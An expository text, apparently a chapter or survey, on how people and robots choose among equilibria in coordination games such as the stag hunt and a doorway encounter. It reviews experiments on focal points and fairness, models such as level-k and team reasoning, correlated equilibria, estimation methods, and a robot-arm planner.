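This follows from the formula, in which raising your number by one step costs 0.10 and gains 0.20 if the lowest number in the group rises with it. The step is worth taking only if the chance that *everyone* else goes at least that high is above 1/2. A single partner must be more than 50% likely to go that high, but if there are 15 others who choose independently, each must be more than about 95.5% likely to do so.

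Van Huyck and his co-authors also ran some rounds with no penalty for picking a number above the group's minimum, and play quickly became efficient. When they restored the penalty, choices fell again despite this good precedent. In pairs, people who kept the same partner learned to pick 7, but people who changed partners did not. A robot that meets a different pedestrian at every door is in the same position as the people who changed partners.

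Devetag and Ortmann surveyed the experiments that followed and concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They found that coordination improves under conditions such as a higher payoff at the best equilibrium, smaller losses from trying for it, more rounds and finer steps between actions. Communication also helps. In a stag hunt where hunting stag pays 1,000 if both players do it and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always pays 800, subjects who couldn't communicate mostly failed to reach the stag equilibrium. One-way messages reduced these failures, and two-way messages eliminated them. Aumann's objection to talk from the previous section has less force in this game, because a player who plans to hunt hare gets 800 whatever the partner does and so gains nothing by luring the partner towards the stag.

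### Focal points

The payoffs distinguish the equilibria in a stag hunt, but not when two people passing in a corridor need to choose compatible sides. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems by finding a focal point, an equilibrium that each expects the other to expect because something makes it stand out. He tried this out in informal surveys. In one, two people each claim part of $100 and get their claims only if the total is no more than $100. Almost everyone asked for $50.

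Answers can also coincide because people happen to like the same things. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) therefore asked some subjects just to pick an item and others to pick the same item as a partner. Bardsley and Ule (2012), in *Focal Points Revisited*, note that the two groups answered differently in relatively few of these tasks. A 2010 experiment by Bardsley and co-authors added a third group, who guessed what somebody else had picked. Given Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, the most common pick was Jaguar and the most common guess was Ferrari. But subjects trying to match a partner most often chose Ford, the only ordinary brand on the list. They were apparently looking for the option easiest to single out rather than the one they or others liked best.

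Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that this ability is fragile. Their players chose between options labelled X and Y and earned money only if they matched. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, give the figures. When a match paid both players $5 whichever option they chose, 76% chose X, so two random players would match 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). In other versions, matching on one option paid one player $5 and the other slightly more, and the other option reversed this:

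| Payoffs from a match | Chose X | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents made the players match less often than if they had tossed coins. When the larger payoff was $5.10, the players whom option X favoured were less likely to choose it than the others were. When it was $6 or $10, most players chose the option that favoured them. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tripled all payoffs, which made people follow the label more often when both players earned the same, but not when their interests conflicted.

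Labels do better if the task looks like sharing something. In a bargaining game that Isoni and colleagues describe, two players each have a base on a grid with two valuable discs. Each claims a disc without seeing the other's claim, and if they claim the same disc, both get nothing. This resembles the doorway more closely than X and Y do, because the players have to take different roles. When the discs were equally valuable and each lay nearer to one of the bases, pairs earned 84% of the available money, against 47% when the positions gave no such hint. With unequal discs, the hint was weaker:

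| Values of the discs | Players who claimed the disc nearer to them (left, right) | Money earned with the hint | Money earned without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 76%, 78% | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 66%, 62% | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 66%, 52% | 37% | 35% |

The harm to coordination could come from the unequal payoffs themselves or from each player wanting a different outcome. To separate these explanations, Isoni and colleagues designed a "pizza night" game, where the same player gets the larger payoff in both equilibria, so the payoffs are unequal but the players' interests don't conflict. Players agreed more often in this game than in the battle of the sexes, even at payoffs of 17 and 4, so most of the harm comes from conflict. In another version, players who didn't know each other's values followed the hint less often than players who knew they were in conflict, so hiding the conflict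 doesn't seem to help.

A hint can also point to a person instead of an option. Cooper and co-authors (1993) ran a battle of the sexes in which each player, Row and Column, earned 600 at their preferred equilibrium, 200 at the other one and nothing if they mismatched. The players reached Row's preferred equilibrium 19% of the time. The mixed equilibrium predicts almost exactly this figure, since each player insists with probability 3/4, and the chance that Row insists while Column gives in is 3/4 × 1/4, or about 19%. When Row chose first, the figure rose to 62%, although Column couldn't see Row's choice. It was 63% when Row could have taken a safe payoff of 100 instead of playing, which is less than Row would get at either equilibrium. When Row could send Column a message, it was 96%.

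In standard theory, an unseen first move changes nothing, but it evidently gave people a reason to treat Row as the one who goes first. Reaching a doorway a moment earlier might work the same way. Other such cues are more troubling. Holm (2000) told Swedish students their partner's gender, and both men and women insisted on their preferred equilibrium more often when their partner was a woman. This helped mixed pairs coordinate but made coordination harder for pairs of women. A robot that learned to predict people from such data could end up pushing ahead of women.

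Repeated play eases the conflict because players can take turns, which strangers who meet only once can't do. *Compromise or Alternation?* reports on pairs who played 60 rounds of a game with two unequal equilibria and a compromise. The pairs coordinated in at least 87% of rounds in every treatment.

### Do people choose the fairer equilibrium?

Schelling's $100 question suggests that fairness can itself be a focal point. López-Pérez, Pintér and Kiss (2015), in *Does Payoff Equity Facilitate Coordination?*, turned this into a selection rule that they call Equity: choose the pure equilibrium with the smallest gap between the highest and lowest payoff. They asked 126 students in Madrid to play six games, each with two pure equilibria, and counted how many of the choices each of several rules predicted:

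| Rule | Choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Risk dominance | 66% |
| Equity | 65% |
| Best response to a random partner | 54% |
| Highest possible own payoff | 53% |
| Highest total payoff | 52% |
| Best response to someone who best responds to a random partner | 50% |
| Best worst case | 46% |

Since each choice had two options, guessing would predict half of them correctly. Equity and risk dominance often agree, so the games in which they disagree are more informative. In one such game, the equilibria paid (190, 95) and (120, 100). Risk dominance and total payoff both favour the first, but 60% of the students chose the action that leads to the second. In another, the equilibria paid (90, 100) and (40, 40), and only 37% chose the equal split. People seem to prefer the fairer equilibrium unless it pays both players much less.

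An earlier bargaining experiment shows how equality competes with other cues. Mehta and co-authors (1992) gave two players four cards each and paid them £10 to share if they pooled their four aces. When each player held two aces, 95% asked for £5. When one held one ace and the other held three, only about half of each group asked for £5. Of the players with one ace, 33% asked for £2.50, but 12% of those with three aces asked for £7.50. Another 24% of those with three aces asked for £6, a compromise between splitting the money equally and splitting it in proportion to aces.

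The basic doorway game can't be settled by equity, because the two players' payoffs differ by 1 in both pure equilibria. If the person is in a hurry and going first is worth 4 to them instead of 3, the difference grows to 2 when they go first and stays at 1 when the robot does. The more equal outcome is then for the robot to go first, whereas under risk dominance the person goes first. Few people would think it fair for the robot to go first, which suggests that an equal split of money is a poor guide when the payoffs measure urgency.

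### Groups with conventions of their own

The groups in the stag hunt sessions that diverged had different histories, and an experiment on corporate mergers created such differences on purpose. Subjects formed "firms" in the laboratory, each firm developed its own way of working, and the experimenters then merged pairs of firms. Performance fell after the merger. The subjects had expected the merged firm to do better than it did, and they blamed the members of the other firm rather than the clash between two sets of habits.

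Populations can differ in how they choose among equilibria. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Jackson and Xing (2014) in which players from India and the United States had to match on one of three colours. Two of the colours favoured one player, and the third paid both the same. When no colour was highlighted, players most often chose the equal one. When the experimenters highlighted an unequal colour, Indians were more likely than Americans to choose it, while Americans responded more strongly when the equal colour was highlighted. Players earned significantly more with partners from their own population than with partners from the other.

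These results suggest a problem for a robot that learns how to behave in one place and works in another. It may have learned a good convention that its new partners don't follow. If people react as the subjects in the merged firms did, they will think the robot is incompetent, when it has only learned a different convention.

### How far ahead do people think?

Level-k models, one of several proposed explanations for these choices, assume that people reason only a few steps ahead. The models start from an imaginary level-0 player who does not think strategically and, in the simplest version, acts at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. In cognitive hierarchy models, each player instead responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.

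At the door, a level-0 partner goes half the time, which is above the threshold of 0.2, so a level-1 player waits. A level-2 player expects that and goes, and a level-3 player waits again. Two players who think equally far ahead will therefore always mismatch, with two level-1 players both waiting and two level-2 players colliding. In a cognitive hierarchy, level-2 players are more careful because they allow for some random partners. If they believe a share *f* of partners are random, they expect their partner to go with probability *f*/2, so going makes sense only if *f* is below 40%.

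Level-k reasoning can also explain the reversal in the experiment by Crawford and colleagues, where most players gave in when the two payoffs differed by ten cents but held out when they differed by a dollar. Suppose that level-0 players choose the option that favours them 52% of the time. A level-1 player who gives in then earns $5 with probability 0.52, or $2.60 on average. Holding out wins the larger amount with probability 0.48, which averages $2.45 if that amount is $5.10, $2.88 if it is $6 and $4.80 if it is $10. So level-1 players should give in at $5.10 and hold out at $6 and $10, as most subjects did. But this explanation works only if level-0 players favour themselves at a rate within a narrow range, between about 50.5% and 54.5% of the time.

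The model fits other results less well. If level 0 chooses at random, all higher levels hunt hare whenever stag's basin of attraction is below 1/2, so the model does not predict the high stag rates among people who played a single game. In the equity experiment, levels 1 and 2 predicted 54% and 50% of the choices, hardly better than guessing.

### Asking what "we" should do

A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do, given what you will probably do?" They find the combination of actions that is best for the group and play their part in it. In a stag hunt, team reasoners hunt stag. When trying to pick the same car from a list, they look for a rule that would work well if both followed it, such as choosing the odd one out.

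Bardsley and Ule tested team reasoning against best response to a random partner, in a game where the two lead to different choices. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If they choose the same number, each wins that amount. Otherwise, each loses the larger number. Team reasoners should choose 10. Against a random partner, 10 loses 8 on average, while the best choices, 2 and 3, each lose 5.2.

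Of 44 subjects in Amsterdam, 66% chose 10 and only 7% chose 2 or 3. When a computer drew the partner's number at random, the same subjects chose 10 much less often, so they clearly did not expect human partners to choose at random. Their play against the random draw was not optimal, since their most common choice was 1, which loses 5.3 on average, slightly more than choosing 2 or 3 does. The study is small and comes from an unpublished draft, but the gap between 66% and 7% is hard to attribute to chance.

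People don't always reason as a team, even when they have no conflict. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, offered students $5 for choosing the same item as a partner from a set of three. Each set contained two American presidents and one Chinese city, so the city was always the odd one out:

| Set | Chose the city to match a partner | Chose the city when asked which item was different |
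|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 87% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 92% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 80% |

The students easily spotted the odd one out when asked. But once famous names were available, most stopped using it to coordinate and chose much as people did when guessing what others would pick if they weren't trying to coordinate. This looks more like a cognitive hierarchy, in which people respond to what they think others find appealing. How people reason can also differ between populations. In the 2010 experiments by Bardsley and co-authors, 44% of Dutch subjects tried to meet a partner at Mannheim, the only town in a list with four capitals, though only 17% guessed that others would pick it. English subjects with a similar list ignored the odd one out, Calais, and 61% chose Paris.

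At the doorway, a rule such as "whoever is nearer goes first" would make both players better off, but only if both think of it. Without such a cue, the best that team reasoning can recommend is that both players go with the same probability, 1/6. That gives each player about 0.42 on average, barely more than the 0.4 of the mixed equilibrium. Asking what "we" should do therefore helps a lot when one outcome is best for both players, but hardly at all when the outcomes differ only in who gets the better part.

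### Thinking with a few samples

Nobandegani and Shultz, in *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Account of Human Coordination Strategies*, explain people's choices by limited mental effort. In their model, people estimate an action's value from a few imagined outcomes instead of working out a full average. They show that the model, unlike Harsanyi and Selten's theory, can account for how coordination changes with time pressure and with the balance between payoff dominance and risk dominance.

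As a simplified example of sampling, suppose that a hunter in the stag hunt with a basin of 1/3 thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. With a full calculation, this hunter would always choose hare. A hunter who imagines just one encounter has a 50% chance of picturing the partner hunting stag, and would then choose stag too. With five imagined encounters, stag looks better only if the partner hunts it in at least four of them, which happens 19% of the time. Sampling therefore makes choices change gradually with the basin of attraction instead of switching at a sharp threshold, and people's choices do change gradually.

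Almost any kind of random error would also blur the threshold, so this pattern isn't specific evidence for the sampling model. Evidence about time pressure is more specific. The model also doesn't explain where the initial belief of 50% comes from, and the experiments on context and conventions suggest that people's choices depend heavily on this belief.

None of these accounts explains all the data. Team reasoning does best when the players' interests coincide and the solution is easy to see. Level-k reasoning explains more when interests conflict or when several options are prominent. Isoni and colleagues conclude that people may use different kinds of reasoning in different games, and that researchers don't yet know which kind is the default.

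### When the partner is a computer

All these accounts assume people respond to what they expect the partner to do. Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive ability and the effect of strategic uncertainty*, tested this by removing uncertainty about the partner's choice. In their game, which goes back to Selten and Rosenthal, the first player can take a safe payoff or rely on the second player. In one version, the safe payoff is 9.75 euros, and relying on the second player pays 10 if that player acts reliably and 3 otherwise. The second player always earns more by being reliable once the first has relied on them.

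Some subjects played ten rounds with human partners. Others played with a computer, and the instructions told them in bold type that it would always choose the reliable action, so relying on it always paid more than playing safe. In the version above, subjects relied on their partner in 49% of choices with humans and 77% with the computer. In a second version with the same payoffs for the first player, the shares were 45% and 69%. Uncertainty about the partner clearly matters, but even without it, subjects chose the lower-paying option 23% of the time in the first version and 31% in the second.

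The caution towards human partners was sensible. With those payoffs, relying on the partner earns more on average than playing safe only if the partner is reliable at least 96% of the time. The human partners were reliable 81% of the time in the first version and 92% in the second, so playing safe was the better choice in both. Two other versions had a safe payoff of 8.50 and a smaller loss, which lowers the required reliability to 57%. In those versions, people relied on a human partner about three quarters of the time, and on the computer 77% and 87% of the time.

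Hanaki and colleagues also gave some subjects a test of abstract reasoning. Those with high scores relied on a human partner in 5.8 rounds out of ten and on the computer in 8.8. For those with low scores, the figures were 5.0 and 5.4, so the computer's perfectly predictable behaviour made almost no difference to them. A robot with a simple, well-advertised policy therefore probably won't make every pedestrian respond in the best way, at least among people who have had only a few encounters with it.

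### What can a robot expect from a stranger?

A robot can make good predictions from the payoffs alone in the extreme cases. Nearly everybody hunts stag in a game with a basin of 0.76 and hare in one with a basin of 0.09, at least after some practice. For games in between, the robot also needs to know about the setting and what the person's group is used to.

Individuals are harder to predict than groups. López-Pérez and colleagues assigned each subject to whichever of five types best fitted the choices that person had already made, and 19% of the choices still did not fit. A robot that meets a stranger has no past choices to use, and it cannot tell whether the person is thinking one step ahead, looking for a fair outcome or not thinking about the robot at all.

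At the doorway, predictions about people in general are useful when a cue is for the person to go first, but not when it is for the robot to go first. The nearest laboratory equivalent is perhaps the game with discs worth 6 and 5, in which about 23% of players ignored the cue and claimed the disc further from them. If people ignore a cue at the door equally often, the robot should wait when the cue is for the person to go first, which is worth 1.54 on average. When the cue is for the robot to go first, there is still a 23% chance that the person goes. Going is then worth about 0.01 on average and waiting 0.46, so the robot should wait again.

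The comparison is rough. People who risk a collision may well be more careful than the laboratory players, for whom a clash cost only the money they could have won. But more people ignore the cue as the conflict between the players' interests grows, and that conflict is greater with the doorway payoffs of 3 and 2 than with 6 and 5. A message makes a much bigger difference. If an announcement by the robot worked as well as Row's messages did, the person would go at most 4% of the time, and going first would be worth about 2.5 to the robot.

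## What does it mean to select by a distribution over equilibria?

Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects one equilibrium for each game. A robot that deals with strangers can instead use a distribution over equilibria, which assigns each equilibrium a probability. At the doorway, the robot might assign 70% to the equilibrium in which it goes first, 30% to the one in which the person goes first, and 0% to the mixed equilibrium.

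Wolpert and Bono (2014) point out in *Distribution-valued Solution Concepts* that game theory usually predicts a set, such as the set of Nash equilibria, without giving the relative likelihood of its members. They argue for a probability distribution over all combinations of strategies, including those that aren't equilibria. A distribution over equilibria is narrower because it leaves out a partner who isn't playing any equilibrium.

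The 70% could be the chance that both players receive a random signal to let the robot go first, the robot's confidence that the person expects it to go first, or the share of encounters in which people in this town let the robot go first.

### A signal that both players see

A lamp above the door could turn green or red with equal probability. The robot goes first and the person waits if it is green, and they do the reverse if it is red. Neither gains by ignoring the lamp if the other follows it, because each colour leads to a pure equilibrium. Each player goes first half the time and gets an average payoff of 2.5.

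This works only because both players see the same lamp. If each of them privately tosses a coin to choose between the two equilibria, they choose different ones half the time and do worse than in the mixed equilibrium, where they also randomise separately but rarely go:

| | Robot first | Person first | Both wait | Both go | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One public coin | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.5 |
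| Mixed equilibrium | 16% | 16% | 64% | 4% | 0.4 |
| Two private coins | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | −1.25 |

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) describes a more general kind of signal. A device draws a combination of actions from a distribution that the players know, and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. At the door, the chance that the device has told the person to go must be at most 0.2 when it tells the robot to go, and at least 0.2 when it tells the robot to wait. The same conditions apply to the person's advice, with the roles reversed. The lamp meets both conditions, since its two chances are 0 and 1.

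A mixed equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the device draws independently for each player. Any lottery over Nash equilibria, such as the lamp, is also a correlated equilibrium, but some correlated equilibria are not such lotteries. In Aumann's version of chicken, two drivers get 6 each if both swerve. If neither does, they crash and get 0 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The device picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on, so obeying gives 4 on average and disobeying gives 3.5. A driver told to drive on knows that the other will swerve, so obeying gives 7 and disobeying gives 6. Each driver averages 5, while no lottery over the Nash equilibria can give both more than 4.67.

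In the doorway game, private advice of this sort cannot give the two players a higher total payoff than the lamp does. Their payoffs add up to 5 when exactly one player goes and to less otherwise, and with the lamp, exactly one player always goes.

The players still have to agree on the signal. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) includes a traffic game much like the doorway game. Both players wait 83% of the time in its mixed equilibrium. A coin toss is a correlated equilibrium there and does much better, but Marris and colleagues stress that the players first need a way to agree on the distribution behind the signal. In the doorway game, if the lamp is green with probability *w*, the robot averages 2 + *w* and the person 3 − *w*, so they disagree about *w* just as they disagreed about who should go first.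 Marris and colleagues make an exception for signals that are already part of the game, such as traffic lights at a junction. Even then, both players must read the colours the same way. A person who thinks green is for people will collide with the robot on green and stand still with it on red, which averages −5 for each of them.

When the players see the signal can also matter. *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’: Back to the roots* (Forges and Ray, 2024) gives an example by Myerson in which the first player can stay out, so that both get 3, or enter a battle of the sexes that pays 7 to one player and 2 to the other. If a fair coin selects between the two equilibria after the first player has entered, each player averages 4.5. If the first player sees the coin before deciding, they enter only when it selects the equilibrium that pays them 7, so the second player never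 gets more than 3.

In the experiments that Forges and Ray review, most subjects follow a mediator's recommendations. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) found that players of a chicken game followed about 75% of recommendations when obeying was an equilibrium, and 53% when it was not. Even the higher rate would be too low in the doorway example. If people obeyed only 75% of instructions to wait, going would be worth −0.25 to the robot and waiting 0.5, so the robot should wait even on green.

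### A belief that only one player holds

Most doors have no lamp, so the 70% describes only what the robot thinks, and the person may think something quite different. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the person expects the robot to go first, and the person is 90% sure that the robot expects the person to go first. Both go, and each gets −10 after expecting 1.7 on average.

Aumann gives conditions under which such beliefs are consistent with one another. In his model, each player chooses a definite action, and the probabilities describe how unsure the other players are about that choice. He assumes that the players start from the same probabilities, differ only in the information they have received since, and always choose the action with the highest expected payoff given that information. He proves that the distribution of their actions is then a correlated equilibrium, as if a device were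 advising them.

The shared starting point is called the common prior assumption. *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) describes it as controversial. Aumann defends it, arguing that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He also shows how little remains without it. In one of his examples, two players of a zero-sum game can each expect to win 3 from the other while acting rationally on their own beliefs.

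The assumption is a strong one for a robot and a stranger. They can have different information, but each must know what kinds of information the other might have. The robot may have learned from recordings made in another town, while the person has years of experience with doors and perhaps none with robots. The robot should therefore treat its distribution as its own estimate, which may be wrong and which the person may not share.

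A belief about equilibria also differs from a belief that the person is randomising, even when both give the same prediction. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20% chance the person will go. If this is because everyone randomises as in the mixed equilibrium, seeing this person go once leaves the chance at 20% for their next meeting. But if it is because one person in five always expects to go first, seeing this person go raises it to 100%.

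### Estimating how often people play each equilibrium

A distribution over equilibria can also describe how often each equilibrium occurs across a population, even though every pair may be certain which one to play. For example, if the nearer player always goes first and robots are nearer in 70% of encounters, robots go first 70% of the time, but every pair knows what to do. A robot that relied only on the 70% would ignore the distances that everyone else uses to decide.

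Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, developed a method for estimating such frequencies from records of what players did. The idea is easiest to follow when the analyst already knows the payoffs. Suppose the records of many doorway encounters look like this:

- The robot goes first in 61.6% of them.
- The person goes first in 31.6%.
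- Both wait in 6.4%.
- Both go in 0.4%.

Only the mixed equilibrium of the three produces standoffs, and it does so 64% of the time. Players must therefore be using it in 10% of encounters for standoffs to occur in 6.4% of them. It also contributes 1.6 percentage points to each of the first two shares. Subtracting those points leaves 60% for the equilibrium in which the robot goes first and 30% for the one in which the person does.

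The method assumes that both players in each encounter follow the same equilibrium. If two people both wait because each expects the other to go first, the method therefore counts them as playing the mixed equilibrium, even though neither is randomising. Sometimes this error is detectable in the data. The mixed equilibrium produces one collision for every 16 standoffs, so if collisions are as common as standoffs, some encounters must not follow any of the three equilibria. The assumption is a serious limitation for a robot, because these mismatched expectations are what it needs to predict.

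Analysts usually don't know the payoffs either, and then the records alone are not enough. In a game with two players and two actions each, Bajari and colleagues count four unknown payoffs, even after fixing the payoff of one action per player. The records give only three independent numbers, because the shares of the four outcomes must add up to 100%. Bajari and colleagues propose two ways to solve this problem.

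One way to estimate a distribution over equilibria is to start with extreme cases. Somebody running for a train will almost certainly go first, so whether the other player waits or pushes through depends only on that player's own payoffs. With enough such cases, an analyst can work out the payoffs and then use ordinary cases to estimate how often people play each equilibrium.

The alternative is to find something that changes one player's payoffs without changing the other's, and that has no direct influence on which equilibrium they play. When two people meet at a door, one of them being late for a meeting might qualify, unless people believe that whoever is in a hurry should go first. In that case, lateness would directly influence the choice of equilibrium.

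Larger games are harder, because they can have more equilibria than the records have independent numbers. Finding the equilibria is also slow. Bajari and colleagues needed up to 20 minutes of computer time to find all equilibria of a single game with five players and two actions each. To keep the number of unknowns small, they assume a formula in which each equilibrium gets a score, the sum of one coefficient for each feature it has. Its probability is then

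e^score ÷ (the sum of e^score over all equilibria of the game).

They applied the method to 414 paving contracts that the California Department of Transportation awarded in 1999 and 2000. Preparing a bid costs money, and bidding is less attractive when strong rivals also bid, so a contract can have several equilibria in which different firms take part. The firms cannot legally discuss their plans with each other. The researchers modelled whether each of the four largest firms would bid, and used its distance from the site as something that mainly affects its own profit. In the results below, the last column compares an equilibrium that has the feature with one that is otherwise the same:

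| Feature of the equilibrium | Coefficient (95% interval) | Effect on its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total profit | 6.44 (5.62 to 7.51) | about 620 times as likely |
| Highest Nash product among pure equilibria | 4.41 (2.97 to 6.48) | about 80 times as likely |
| Pareto dominated (another equilibrium is better for some firms and worse for none) | −5.38 (−6.72 to −4.10) | about 1/220 as likely |
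| Pure strategies | −1.35 (−2.49 to 0.20) | about 1/4 as likely |

The Nash product multiplies the firms' payoffs, and Bajari and colleagues include it because of Harsanyi and Selten's argument for risk dominance. Total profit matters most, which they interpret as a sign of tacit collusion. They also conclude that firms play mixed equilibria more often than pure ones, but the evidence for this is much weaker because the interval includes zero.

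The coefficients may not carry over to strangers at a door, who haven't spent years bidding against each other, but the formula is more useful. If the robot scored the doorway equilibria only on these payoff features, the two pure ones would tie and the mixed one would get almost no probability. To favour one of the pure equilibria, the robot needs a feature that is not in the payoff table, such as "the nearer player goes first". If that feature had a coefficient of 0.85, the equilibrium in which the nearer player goes first would get a probability of 70%.

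### The most probable equilibrium or the highest expected payoff?

Suppose a robot believes there is a 70% chance that the person expects it to go first and a 30% chance that the person expects it to wait. As shown earlier in the doorway example, the expected payoff is then −0.9 for going and 0.6 for waiting. The two natural ways to turn this belief into an action lead to different choices.

- Under the **most-probable-equilibrium rule**, the robot plays its part in the 70% equilibrium and goes.
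- Under the **expected-payoff rule**, the robot takes the action with the higher average payoff, so it waits.

The robot should wait, even though it expects a standoff 70% of the time if it waits and a mismatch only 30% of the time if it goes. The most-probable-equilibrium rule minimizes mismatches, which is the right aim only if all mismatches are equally bad. Here, waiting when it should have gone loses the robot 3 (it gets 0 instead of 3), while going when it should have waited loses it 12 (it gets −10 instead of 2).

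Let *r* be the probability that the person expects the robot to go first. Under the expected-payoff rule, the robot goes only if *r* is above 0.8, because going is worthwhile only when the person is less than 20% likely to go. Under the most-probable-equilibrium rule, it goes whenever *r* is above 0.5. The rules therefore disagree only when *r* is between 0.5 and 0.8. In that range, the most-probable-equilibrium rule makes the robot go even though waiting has a higher expected payoff, and the loss grows as *r* falls. At *r* = 0.75, the expected payoff is −0.25 for going and 0.5 for waiting. At *r* = 0.55, it is −2.85 for going and 0.9 for waiting.

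The threshold of 0.8 depends on the payoff for a collision. If that payoff is −1, either kind of mistake lowers the robot's payoff by 3, and the threshold falls to 0.5. This is the only case in which the rules agree whatever the robot believes. If the collision payoff is 0, the threshold is 0.4, and only the expected-payoff rule sends the robot through the door when its belief is between 0.4 and 0.5.

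Giving some probability to the mixed equilibrium doesn't change the comparison between going and waiting. In that equilibrium, the person goes 20% of the time, and the robot's expected payoff is 0.4 for either action. The robot should go if the equilibrium in which it goes first is more than four times as probable as the one in which the person goes first, whatever probability is left for the mixed one.

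When the robot has more than two actions, its best choice may not belong to any equilibrium that it considers possible. Suppose the robot can also take a detour through another corridor, which is worth 1 to it whatever the person does and leaves the door free. If it knew that the person would wait, it would go and get 3. If it knew that the person would go, it would wait and get 2. The detour is therefore not part of either pure equilibrium. The only equilibrium that includes it is a mixed one, to which this robot assigns zero probability. But with the 70/30 belief, the detour is the best choice because its expected payoff is 1, compared with 0.6 for waiting and −0.9 for going. The same is true for any *r* between 0.5 and about 0.85.

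The detour is the best choice overall because it is never far from the best action, while going and waiting are each a poor choice against one kind of person. A robot that considers only the actions it would take in the equilibria it thinks likely will overlook such compromises.

The most-probable-equilibrium rule still appeals to engineers because the robot only has to plan for one equilibrium. Under the expected-payoff rule, the robot must evaluate each of its actions against every equilibrium with a noticeable probability. Both rules choose the same action once one equilibrium is probable enough, but how probable it has to be depends on how much the robot would lose by planning for the wrong one.

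### Where the probabilities can come from

A norm such as "the nearer player goes first" singles out an equilibrium, but the robot also needs to know how many people follow the norm. It should rely on the norm to go first only if more than 80% of people follow it. Bansal and colleagues combine norms with the partner's personality, hypothesizing that people use both to choose an equilibrium.

A robot can estimate the missing number from data. Suppose it starts by treating every possible share of people who wait, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, once it has met *n* people who all waited, the probability that the next one will wait is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After three people, this is exactly 0.8, and after a fourth it is worthwhile for the robot to go. If one person has gone, at least eight others must have waited before going is worthwhile. This calculation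 assumes that the next person comes from the same population and faces a similar situation. Records of how people treat each other may be a poor guide to how they treat a robot.

If the robot has neither a norm nor data, it might give every equilibrium the same weight, following the principle of insufficient reason. If it counts only the two pure equilibria, the person goes with probability 0.5. If it also counts the mixed one, the probability is 0.4. The robot should wait in both cases. If none of these probabilities can be trusted, the robot could prepare for the worst case instead.

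### Counting the same equilibrium several times

If the robot gives every equilibrium equal weight, its belief about who will go first depends on how finely its planner divides up the equilibria. Suppose the planner finds nine slightly different paths by which the robot could go first, all equally good for both players, and lists each as a separate equilibrium, but lists only one in which the person goes first. The robot now has a 90% belief that the person will wait, so it goes, even though it has learned nothing new about the person. If half of the people at this door actually expect to go first, the robot will average −3.5.

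The most-probable-equilibrium rule can also go wrong in the other direction, even when the probabilities are sound. Starting from the 70/30 belief, suppose the planner splits the 70% evenly among three paths, about 23% each. The equilibrium in which the person goes first still has 30% and is now the most probable, so the robot switches from going to waiting. Waiting is the better action here, but the split is a bad reason to switch. The split doesn't affect the expected-payoff rule, because the person waits in all three cases and their probabilities still add up to 70%.

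Mixed equilibria also inflate the count. If two people have to choose the same one of four equally good meeting points, the game has 15 equilibria, one for each set of points over which they might both randomise. Only four are pure, so equal weights would put 73% of the probability on the 11 mixed equilibria, in which the two people often miss each other.

Marris and colleagues note that when two actions have identical payoffs, an algorithm can keep just one of them and adjust the calculation. Near-duplicates are harder to remove because there is no obvious point at which two paths become different equilibria. A robot that uses the expected-payoff rule can sensibly group the equilibria by what the person does in them and assign probabilities to the groups first. At the doorway, the groups are "the person goes" and "the person waits". In a corridor, they might be "the person keeps left" and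 "the person keeps right", however many paths the planner finds on each side.

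## How can a robot combine a social norm with what it sees one person do?

A robot can use a norm such as "the nearer player goes first" to predict what a stranger will do before either of them moves. Once they start moving, the robot can also see whether this person is hanging back or pressing on. At the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2020, Bansal and colleagues presented a method called Bayes-Nash, which turns each kind of evidence into a probability for every equilibrium and then multiplies the two probabilities.

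They designed it for what they call parallel play, a term psychologists use for small children who play beside each other rather than together. They tested it on the two arms from the first section, which have two joints each and move objects on a shared surface. Earlier robot planners also computed equilibria for shared spaces. But according to Bansal and colleagues, some of these planners found only one equilibrium because of how their designers set up the problem, and Gabler and co-authors (2017) did not mention how their pick-and-place planner should choose among several.

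### From sampled paths to a short list of equilibria

The planner first reduces continuous movement to a small table like the one for the doorway, but its entries are costs, so lower numbers are better.

1. It samples seven paths to the goal for each arm, using an algorithm that grows random branches until one arrives. It then adds an eighth plan, which is to stay still.
2. It simulates all 64 combinations. An arm's cost is the time it takes to reach its goal, or infinity if the arms collide.
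3. It keeps the combinations that are pure Nash equilibria and drops any that are worse for both arms than another equilibrium. The ones left are called Pareto-optimal.
4. It gives each remaining equilibrium a probability, picks the most probable one, and moves the robot along its own part of it.
5. After a short time, or on detecting a collision, it starts again from the new positions.

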